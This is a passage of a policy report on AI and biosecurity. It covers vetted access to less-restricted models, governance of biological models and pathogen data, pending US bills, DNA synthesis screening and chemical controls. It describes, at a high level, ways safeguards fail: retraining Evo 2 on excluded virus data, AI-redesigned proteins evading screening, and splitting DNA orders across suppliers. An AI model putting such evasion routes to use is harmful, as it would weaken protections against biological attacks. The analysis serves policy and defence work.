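Continuing review also requires records of how customers use the model. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It plans to let businesses store the data in cloud infrastructure they control while its automated monitoring runs on it, which would allow it to monitor customers with zero data retention. Until then, some customers in its cybersecurity programme may use Mythos 5.2 without retention. Anthropic's page does not mention the same exception for life scientists, and Anthropic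 should not make one.

Letting customers store their own logs protects trade secrets and patients' data, but investigators would probably need the customer's help to read a suspicious exchange. An honest university would probably help, but a front company for a weapons programme would refuse, so the contract should allow the developer to suspend access when a customer refuses. Even a 30-day log covers only part of a year-long project, so a reviewer would need summaries of earlier use to notice a gradual change.

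### Who would lose out

The conditions for trusted access are much easier for a drug company to meet than for a four-person laboratory, which may have no one to oversee insider threats and no practical way to divide sensitive duties among its staff. OpenAI also asks for "enterprise-grade" security in its form for GPT-Rosalind. An independent scientist has no institution to make these promises.

Scientists in poorer countries could also find it harder to get access. Reviewers in California may not recognise their institutions or be able to check their documents, and the AI company may not operate in their country. A small public-health laboratory may therefore have to respond to an outbreak without the best tools, even though a wealthy university far away can use them.

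Price may not be the main obstacle for many of these scientists, since neither a low price nor a subsidy helps someone who cannot pass the vetting. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input to Mythos 5.2 and $40 per million of output, slightly less than the $10 and $50 that IntuitionLabs lists for Fable 5.1, which has unrestricted access. OpenAI covers the cost of GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers working on disease detection, diagnostics and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

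A developer can also expand support for scientists without lifting safeguards. Anthropic is offering 10,000 free or discounted places to research teams whose leaders work at academic or non-profit institutions. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, teams in biology and chemistry must still use its Opus models, because Fable blocks professional biology and drug development.

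Supporters of graded access can reply that it gives scientists answers that a blanket refusal would deny to everyone. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, researchers objected that it diverted biology questions to a weaker model (pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*). The August update greatly reduced these diversions but left the model unsuitable for professional research, and Anthropic said trusted access would close the gap (The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*). A virologist who passes the vetting is better off, and one who fails is no worse off because the public model is still available.

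That reply is persuasive as long as developers keep improving the public filter. Once large drug companies have their own access, they have less reason to complain when the filter blocks a harmless question, and those complaints may have been the main pressure on developers to fix it. Developers should therefore publish how often the public filter blocks legitimate biology questions, as well as how many people they admit to the vetted programme.

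How much a scientist loses by being denied access to Mythos depends on how much better it is than Opus, which the public can use. In Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. That gap is small, but the public uses Opus with safeguards on, and one company's test of one task is weak evidence about research in general. If the gap is small, restricting Mythos also provides little protection unless the filters on Opus work well.

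### Should the checks be mandatory?

Egan and Heim's proposal would require cloud companies, not chatbot developers, to check their customers. The November chip rule comes somewhat closer to requiring checks on model users. Katten explains that it covers data-centre customers who train or provide models for companies from the restricted countries. An AI developer that rents chips abroad may therefore have to find out whether it serves such companies on a large scale.

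The US government has also influenced access to Mythos 5, which was unavailable for a time in 2026. Anthropic restored the model to some US organisations after the government lifted export controls and approved their access. Neither this episode nor the chip rule sets a standard for vetting biologists.

Requiring every chatbot user to show identification would be excessive. Hundreds of millions of people, including those asking about an embarrassing illness, would have to give up their anonymity. Most dangerous users could probably produce a valid document, and people who refused could run an open-weight model instead. Companies would also have to store copies of the documents, which thieves could steal.

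A narrower law could cover models above a set level of biological capability. The developer would have to either maintain strong safeguards or verify each user's identity, sponsor and project, and then log and regularly review their use. The duty should depend on the model's capability, because a law that applied only when a company lifted its safeguards would exempt a company that had none. Responsible developers already do much of this, so the law would mainly affect competitors willing to sell the same capability to anyone who pays.

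The government could reduce the burden on small laboratories by letting a scientist apply once for a credential that every developer could accept. The Federal Select Agent Program already registers laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, so it could verify some applicants. A university, professional society or foreign health ministry could sponsor scientists who work alone or in a small laboratory. Developers would still have to approve each project, since the credential would show only who the scientist was.

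A shared credential would also make a mistaken refusal more serious, because it could shut a scientist out of every leading model at once. Rejected applicants should be told why and be able to appeal to someone outside the AI companies. A developer that suspects misuse should be able to suspend access immediately and let the user appeal afterward.

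## How are biological AI models and their training data governed?

Developers of biological AI models mostly decide for themselves which safeguards to use. The United States briefly had one rule aimed at these models, a reporting duty in a 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Researchers have since proposed restricting access to the most dangerous models, or to the data needed to train them. Three bills that OpenAI endorsed in September 2026 would mainly build infrastructure for biological research, though one could also be used to control dangerous data.

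### Why rules for chatbots fit poorly

Most rules for frontier developers are written for large companies that run general-purpose models on their own servers and can monitor how people use them. Biological models often come from small university teams that release the weights openly, and California's SB 53 does not cover most of these models.

Biological models also differ greatly. General-purpose models make up about 13% of the database in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. That category combines frontier language models with broad biological models such as ESM3, for proteins, and Evo 2, for DNA. Many of the others do one job, such as designing a small molecule that binds to a chosen protein. A smaller group, more relevant to weapons, predicts properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads or whether it resists drugs.

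Monitoring for suspicious users also works less well for biological models than for chatbots. A chatbot user may explain why they want to know something, but a protein model's user may enter only a sequence and get another one back. A duty to report users who show intent to cause harm would therefore rarely apply, even if the developer kept logs.

In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead argues that biological AI tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy. The skill needed to use them currently limits how many people could misuse them, but AI agents are reducing the skill required.

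In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov surveyed more than 360 biological models and found that only about 3%, or roughly 11, had any safeguards. A model without safeguards isn't necessarily dangerous. One that predicts whether two proteins interact, for example, may need none. A more useful survey would first identify the models that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, then count how many of those have safeguards.

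### What the 2023 threshold caught and missed

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report to the federal government if they used more than 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The threshold for other models was a thousand times higher, at 10^26 operations. The reports had to cover cybersecurity, red-teaming and other ways of managing risk.

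Evo 2, which its developers released a month after Trump revoked the order, shows why the order's lower threshold for biological models mattered. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times its parameters times the units of data it trained on. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, which gives roughly 2 × 10^24 operations. That is about 20 times the order's biological threshold, but well below the EU's 10^25 and the 10^26 in the US state laws.

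Yet Evo 2's developers had left the most worrying viruses out of its training data. The order would have made them report anyway, because the threshold was based only on the amount of computing and the general type of data. A much smaller model trained entirely on experiments with dangerous viruses could have stayed below the threshold.

Specialised models were the most likely to fall outside the reporting requirement. The largest protein language models, which learn general patterns from sequences, use about ten times as much computing power as the largest specialised protein models, according to Epoch AI. A model that predicts one dangerous property could therefore be more relevant to weapons but less likely to trigger a report. Someone who adapted an existing model with a little extra training would also have used little computing power of their own.

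The lower threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological data, which left another gap. A language model trained mostly on ordinary text was subject to the higher threshold even if its training data also included a large amount of biology. The order also addressed companies, so a university laboratory could have argued that it had no duty to report.

*AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article by several of the researchers who later proposed controls on data, suggested that regulators oversee biological models trained with very large amounts of computing and data, for example more than 10^26 operations. Regulators would also oversee models trained with less computing on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. The second criterion tracks the danger more closely, but regulators could not apply it without a list of which data is sensitive.

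### Leaving dangerous data out of training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning about dangerous viruses by leaving data about them out of its training. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which this made a model worse at tasks involving viruses. ESM3 performed noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its developers left out viral proteins. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, and the model did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

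Some of the same researchers gave Evo 2 extra training on human viruses that its developers had excluded. It became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of one virus would escape immunity. These computer tests do not prove that the model could design a working virus, but they show that anyone with both the model's parameters and the missing data can partly reverse the exclusion.

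Developers also have to guess which training data to exclude. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of the researchers behind the data proposal, told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Out of caution, some may remove far more than necessary and make their models less useful for vaccine research. Careless developers may remove nothing.

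### Managing access to the model

Under managed access, a developer keeps the model on a server and decides who can use it, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they give vetted biologists less restricted chatbots. Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello proposed managed access for biological models in a January 2026 report for NTI | bio, a biosecurity programme. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, describes their framework.

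They divide biological models into four levels of risk, from very low to high. A predictor of protein interactions is very low risk. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with data on how those pathogens behave is high risk. The checks on users range from none to documents about each project and oversight by an institution, depending on the model's risk and the type of access. A user who sends requests to the developer's server needs less checking than one who downloads the parameters, because the developer can still monitor the first user and cut off access.

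The blogger praises the framework but doubts that academics will adopt it. He serves on promotion committees, which reward scientists for publishing open code and freely downloadable models. He says that it took years to persuade these committees to value open software, and that most would not see a restricted release as a comparable achievement. A laboratory would also have to pay to keep the model running for years after the grant ended.

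A lack of funding or credit for restricting access to a model is easier to fix than an open release. Funders could pay for shared servers and count a restricted release as a research output. They would have to arrange this before a laboratory publishes its model, because scientists cannot start checking users once the model is online.

### Biosecurity data levels

Controls on data could protect even models that are already public, by denying attackers the data they need to retrain them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels but do not correspond to them. The table summarises the levels and access rules in the more detailed paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues.

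| Level | New data covered | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
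| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced versions of such traits, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. England's OpenSAFELY system already works this way for health records. If scientists trained an AI model on the most hazardous data, they could not export its parameters. This would control the model as well as the data. However, existing environments were not built for large AI training runs, so someone would have to pay for more powerful ones.

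Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would cover private laboratories as well as those with federal grants. Scientists would classify an experiment's data before collecting it, using a simple tool if possible. A committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues want these protections because the committees that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, and scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary.

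The proposal covers only data that scientists have not yet produced. Many virus sequences are already public, so restricting new ones at BDL-1 would do little to stop someone from retraining Evo 2. The case for restricting data at the higher levels is stronger, because experiments that link a virus's genes to its behaviour are expensive and require expertise. Much of the most useful data may therefore not exist yet, and an attacker could not easily produce it.

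That case assumes that models will need experimental data on a virus's traits. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this because cells are too complicated for anyone to predict those traits reliably from genes alone, but they acknowledge that they may be wrong. Some models already predict how well viruses survive and reproduce using only sequences. If larger models can do the same for transmissibility or immune evasion, restricting the experimental data would achieve much less. Developers could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without each type of data.

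The proposed data levels also need clearer definitions. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older US research rules for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because people can answer so differently. Yet their own levels use the same phrase to describe what an AI system could learn from the data. They intend the Board to replace it with objective rules, such as lists of virus families and quantities of data, but scientists would face the same vagueness until it does.

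BDL-1 is especially broad because it covers viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants. A laboratory that sequences a tomato virus would have to put the result behind a managed system. Bloomfield and colleagues say that the vast majority of biological data should stay unrestricted, and a Board could meet that aim by limiting BDL-1 to viruses that infect people or their close animal relatives.

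### The objection from open science

Scientists share data freely because other people can check it, combine it with their own work and find uses its producers never considered. Even simple registration can discourage someone who only wants to see whether a dataset is useful. It could also exclude researchers who don't belong to a well-known institution, who already struggle to get trusted access to chatbots.

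The most serious worry is that controls would slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same University of Virginia academic, applies the data levels to the events of early 2020. Scientists openly shared the virus's first genome on 10 January, before most governments began an emergency response. Vaccine developers were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research on how mutations affected infection and immunity would have belonged in BDL-3 or BDL-4.

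Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would become, so a committee applying this rule might have had to decide before it had the evidence, or before it had even met.

The delay would probably have differed by type of data. A plain genome would fall in BDL-1, so scientists could have obtained it by registering, without waiting for project approval. The higher levels could have caused real delays. One solution would be to suspend the restrictions automatically when a health authority reports human cases of a new disease, and let the Board reimpose them later. Nobody could recall data released in the meantime, so the exception should cover the circulating virus and its natural variants, but not deliberately enhanced ones.

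Support for the proposal may also be narrower than reported. Axios wrote that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues claim only that this group endorsed data controls in general, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. A scientist could favour some control on pathogen data and still object to the framework's five levels.

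Other countries would need similar rules, since a dataset posted abroad is just as easy to download. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts something like it. Until then, American rules could help with data that only American laboratories are producing.

### What the three bills would do

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI endorsed three bipartisan bills in Congress that it said would help prevent AI models from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. The bills are the U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) and *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026), and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Standards and Calibration for American Leadership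 in Engineering Biology Act* (2026) (the SCALE Biology Act). The table compares them as introduced. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

| Bill | What it would create | What it contains on biosecurity | Funding it would authorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Biological Data Act | An Energy Department portal to biological data | Tiered safeguards against misuse; limits on foreign access | $500 million over five years |
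| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act | NIST standards for making federally funded data usable in AI training | Nothing specific, only general cybersecurity | No stated amount |
| SCALE Biology Act | A NIST programme of measurement research and voluntary standards | Research on standards for biosafety and biosecurity | $348 million over five years |

The Web of Biological Data Act has the strongest case for reducing weapons risk. The Energy Department would pay a national laboratory to build a single portal to biological data, particularly data from federally funded research. The laboratory would have two years to test a first version and five to open the portal to US researchers. The finished portal would have to include "tiered safeguards related to the sensitivity of data to prevent misuse of data". It would also have to limit access by adversarial countries and by countries that do not share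 their data in return.

Those words could support something like the data levels but do not require it. The bill does not define sensitive data or mention weapons, and "sensitivity" could refer to patients' privacy as easily as to pathogens. The portal's rules would not stop a scientist from posting the same dataset on another website. An advisory board would have to make the data as usable as possible, and only one of its 12 members would have to be an expert on biosecurity research.

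The portal could even increase the risk if its safeguards were weak. Its data would be in a standard format suitable for training AI models, which would help anyone who got access, whatever their purpose. But the bill provides for regular outside checks of the portal's cybersecurity and access controls.

The sponsors present the bill mainly as a way to compete. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) cites a national commission's conclusion that the United States must treat biological data as a strategic resource to keep or regain its lead in biotechnology. In a related argument for managed access, Judd (2026) writes in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that American data is scattered across incompatible systems, which harms both national security and science. A well-designed portal could address both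 problems, since one system with consistent access rules is easier to protect than many without them.

The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act offers much less support for OpenAI's claim. NIST would define what makes a biological dataset "artificial intelligence-ready" and set policies requiring many federally funded researchers to meet that standard. It would also create a public database where agencies could publish the results. NIST could exclude dangerous material by deciding that a dataset did not qualify, but the bill does not require it to. Without such a requirement, the database could make some pathogen data easier to find and use.

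Under the SCALE Biology Act, NIST would support the development of technical standards that can "inform and address biorisk, biosafety, and biosecurity concerns", and would identify where new standards or other forms of governance are needed to manage risks. Better methods for measuring what a biological model can do would be valuable to regulators, who currently have little information about this. But the standards would be voluntary, and most of the programme concerns measurement for research and manufacturing.

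The House Science Committee approved an amended version of that bill by voice vote in July 2026. Its sponsor withdrew an amendment that would have authorised funding, which suggests that the committee's version authorises none. If so, NIST would have to pay for the biosecurity work with money Congress provides in some other way.

None of the bills would require a developer to test a biological model, add safeguards or report misuse. OpenAI sells AI tools for the life sciences, so it would benefit from better biological data whether or not the bills made anyone safer. That interest is a reason to judge the bills by their texts, which mostly support research. The same data could also speed up work on vaccines and diagnostics, so OpenAI's interest is no reason to oppose the bills.

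Congress could make OpenAI's description more accurate by amending the Web of Biological Data Act. The bill could require experts to classify pathogen data before it enters the portal, and fund the secure computers scientists would need to work with the most dangerous data. Congress could also extend those classifications to the NIST database, so that a dataset restricted in one federal system would not be openly available in the other.

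## How do controls on DNA and chemicals back up controls on AI?

Controls on materials can stop an attacker whom an AI developer missed, because they depend on what he tries to obtain, however he planned the attack. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will make federally funded scientists buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It does not cover private buyers. Controls on chemicals are older but less complete, and the main US programme for securing chemical plants lapsed in 2023.

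### A second chance to catch an attacker

Scientists order custom DNA by sending a company the sequence as a text file, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. It applies whether the sequence came from a public database, a biological AI model or a chatbot that should have refused to provide it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes synthesis companies as one of the few chokepoints between biological know-how on a computer and the ability to use it.

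The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking the US government to make screening compulsory. ChinaTalk points out that synthesis companies, not AI developers, would bear most of the cost, though that doesn't make it a bad rule.

Suppose a model's safeguards stop 70 of 100 would-be attackers and screening of DNA orders stops 80% of the rest. Six get through, compared with 30 without screening. But the same people may get past both. A trained virologist can ask a chatbot questions that look ordinary, and his laboratory may have a good reason to order viral genes. If screening therefore stopped only half of the 30 who got past the model, 15 would get the material.

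### How the United States came to require screening

In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought parts of the smallpox genome by mail order, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. DNA synthesis companies formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. The US Department of Health and Human Services followed with the voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). Its successor, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), was also voluntary and added advice for customers and for makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that produce DNA inside a laboratory.

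Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening them stayed roughly fixed. Software can do most of the screening, but possible matches take up a highly paid employee's time. She wanted the government to require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, so that screening would win them customers. Gammack, an industry executive, similarly complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips the checks may win the order.

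President Biden's 2023 order on AI told agencies to make screening a condition of life sciences funding, according to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI being used to create*. The White House science office published the resulting framework in 2024. From 26 April 2025, most federally funded buyers were to check that their supplier complied, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Suppliers and machine makers vouched for their own compliance in a public statement or a letter to the customer and the funding agency.

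Nine days after that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a revised or replacement framework within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months late. Accounts differ on what applied in the meantime. ChinaTalk says the administration scrapped the 2024 framework, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) treated the framework's next stage as still due on 13 October 2026. From that day, suppliers would have to identify sequences with dangerous functions, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

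The new policy, NSTM-6, came out about three weeks later. The table compares it with the 2024 framework, using the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) and *Manufacturers* (2024) for the older rules and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* for the newer ones. A nucleotide is one letter of a DNA or RNA sequence.

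| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life-science funding |
| Proof that a supplier complies | The supplier's own statement | Certification, backed by government testing |
| Length of sequence screened | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides, with a change due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
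| Suspicious orders | The supplier reports them | The screening service reports flagged orders; the supplier reports concerns it cannot resolve |
| Benchtop machines | Checks on who buys them | Checks on each job as well |

### One order under the new policy

Once NSTM-6 is fully in force, a university laboratory that has a federal grant to develop a vaccine and needs a gene from a virus must order it from a certified "Adherent Supplier". The supplier verifies the customer's identity, then runs the sequence through a screening service that NIST, the federal standards agency, has tested and approved. NIST will also maintain the list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and the algorithm for identifying them.

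Most orders will presumably pass, but the service might flag this one, because a vaccine laboratory has good reason to work with parts of a dangerous virus. If it does, it reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier also investigates, and makes its own report if it can't resolve its concerns. The supplier must keep its records for at least eight years, which could help investigators trace the source of an attack long after the sale.

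With direct reporting, the FBI may hear about a legitimate vaccine project before the supplier has called the laboratory. If many flagged orders turn out to be innocent, agents could stop paying attention. NIST, which will standardise the reporting procedures, should make it easy to mark an order as explained and close the case.

The FBI would also be well placed to connect two weak signals. A chatbot company might report a user whose questions about a virus seemed threatening, and a DNA supplier might report a puzzling order from the same person. Either report alone might not justify much action. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, want better ways to pass such signals to the police. They consider these channels increasingly important alongside refusals and limits on access.

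Screening software also has to keep up with AI. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that some proteins redesigned by AI could evade the software in computer tests, though it did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies released fixes before the study appeared, and argues that someone must keep paying for such updates. NSTM-6 partly addresses the need to keep up by having NIST red-team both the screening services and the suppliers. A certificate based on last year's tests would provide little assurance if the design tools had improved since.

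### Machines and penalties

A laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer can make DNA without ordering it, so a rule for suppliers alone would not cover it. NSTM-6 requires new machines to run only jobs that an approved screening service has authorised. They may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified.

The penalties fall mainly on people who take federal money. The policy ties compliance to payments under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government that lets it recover three times its losses. A recipient that violates the policy can also lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities will probably stop letting individual scientists place their own orders. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects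 much more work for university biosafety officers, according to a *Science* report relayed by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, ending in October 2027. Until then, screening will still depend largely on each supplier's own policies.

### What the policy leaves open

A privately funded laboratory, a company or a person working at home can still buy from any supplier willing to sell. NSTM-6 tells agencies to implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, finds that it includes no mechanism for doing so. Suppliers with both federal and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

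Because of this gap, the policy applies least directly to the kind of person it most needs to stop. A lone attacker probably has neither a grant nor an institution, while federally funded scientists already work in institutions with safety committees and colleagues who might notice something odd. Such an attacker will find it harder to buy dangerous DNA only if enough suppliers screen every customer.

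Esvelt notes that a buyer could also split a sequence into pieces below the 50-nucleotide limit and order them from several suppliers, so that no supplier sees the whole sequence. Monrad and colleagues report that methods of joining short pieces have improved in the past six months. They conclude that screening at the length of whole genes is no longer enough by itself, and favour screening shorter pieces. A service that works for many suppliers could also compare orders across all of them, but biotechnology companies treat unpublished sequences as trade secrets and would want strong guarantees about who could see the comparison.

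Many benchtop machines already in laboratories will not have the new controls. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but does not require it, and Gronvall worries that the machines could be misused. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. Congress could pay for a buy-back to reduce the number of older machines in circulation.

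NIST's funding is also uncertain. The agency must write standards, maintain the list and test both screening services and suppliers, all in under a year. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that the funding is secure. If NIST falls behind, the government would have to either delay the policy or accept untested suppliers.

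### What Congress could add

Congress could close the largest gap by requiring every supplier to screen, whoever the customer is. A statute would be harder to undo than an executive policy, which the next president can rewrite. Two bipartisan bills address screening. The Senate bill is Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026. The House bill is H.R. 10197, apparently the one from August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan that ChinaTalk calls narrower than the Senate's.

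The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would also have NIST set up a "sandbox" where developers could test biosecurity tools. The executive branch would have to review all federal powers over biosecurity, plan how to fill the gaps, and start carrying out the plan as far as existing law allows. That review could address risks that DNA screening can't. It also gives opponents more to object to, and a House bill that focuses more on screening may be easier to pass.

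The Nuclear Threat Initiative sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them. Its preferred law would cover every supplier, reseller and machine maker that sells to US or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screening services against AI-designed sequences. The organisation hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then expire, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them anyway.

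Large synthesis companies support a law for the whole US market. They already pay for screening, so a universal duty would cost them little but burden competitors that don't screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules in its own favour, among the risks. Free or cheap screening software would help small suppliers comply, as would keeping NIST in charge of the technical standards, provided it has enough staff to write them without relying on the largest companies.

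Gammack also worries that states will act one by one. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would require screening in the state, and he thinks buyers could easily avoid a patchwork of such rules by ordering elsewhere.

### Suppliers in other countries

Customers refused in one country could also send their orders to another. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, by ChinaTalk's count. Hopkins is more hopeful, because a foreign company that wants American customers will have to meet American requirements and may find it easiest to screen everyone. That would work best on large exporters and do little about small suppliers that sell only domestically.

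The United Kingdom published screening guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024 but left compliance voluntary, as the United States had before. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA in the EU to carry out screening. Unlike NSTM-6, it would cover private buyers, but the European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the text before it becomes binding. Hopkins also lists New Zealand as having a parallel initiative. A small country that buys most of its DNA from abroad would gain little from regulating domestic suppliers and more from setting conditions on imports.

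Monrad and colleagues set a 2030 target for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. This last aim partly conflicts with certification, because buyers need to know which suppliers are certified, and a public list also shows which are not. Requiring every supplier to be certified would remove the conflict.

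### Chemicals

DNA screening is the newest and most ambitious control on materials, and it covers biological weapons, the threat that experts fear most. But it does not apply to most chemical weapons, so it largely misses the requests that people are known to have made. Most of the users in the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation of ChatGPT had asked about poisons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their ordinary uses. Member states must declare facilities that make or use these chemicals above set amounts, and must accept international inspections. The Australia Group, which has more than 40 member governments, coordinates export licences for chemicals and equipment that could contribute to a weapons programme. These controls mainly target states and large companies. A person planning one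 crime needs far less poison than the amounts that trigger a declaration.

In the United States, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, dealt with theft and sabotage. Companies had to tell the Department of Homeland Security if they held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals. The department identified roughly 3,200 sites as high-risk. Those sites had to write security plans, admit inspectors and let the government check people with access to dangerous areas against its terrorist watchlist.

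The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023, and Congress does not appear to have restored it. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The department can no longer use CFATS to inspect a plant, compel it to fix a broken fence or check a new employee against the watchlist. Plants can still ask the government for advice, and other federal rules cover accidents, transport and security at ports.

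AI does not make it easier to break into a chemical facility, but it might help someone choose what to steal or work out how to use it. If it does, a security programme for these facilities would matter more than it did in 2007. Restoring the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) would be one of the simpler improvements Congress could make, because the rules and the list of chemicals already exist and companies still have much of their experience with them.

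Even a restored programme would do little about small purchases, since it covered sites with large stocks. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, members of the public need a licence to buy certain poisons and explosives precursors, and sellers must report suspicious transactions. The EU's duty to report suspicious purchases covers explosives precursors, so it would catch a would-be poisoner only by chance. A US rule like the British one would fit the known chatbot cases better than anything in NSTM-6, though no government could license every toxic product, because many are widely used at home.

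### What materials controls cannot catch

Checks on purchases will not stop someone who already has the material, as Anthropic suspected was the case with the group studying an animal virus. More broadly, Gronvall points out that researchers can alter organisms in many ways without synthesising DNA from scratch. The federal rules on dangerous organisms cover some of this, but they rely on laboratories to register and on colleagues to notice misuse.

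Pathogens also exist in nature and in freezers, and people can carry or mail them. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Agents cannot tell by looking whether a tube contains altered DNA. Mistakes by legitimate institutions escape the same controls. For years, the US Defense Department mistakenly shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and other countries.

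An attacker may not need their own laboratory, because contract research companies and automated laboratories carry out experiments for paying customers, who may never touch the material. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on these services and on suppliers of live pathogens and plasmids (small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes). Companies that run experiments for others could adopt customer checks like those for DNA suppliers, but they would also have to understand each experiment's purpose, which is harder than comparing a DNA sequence with a list.

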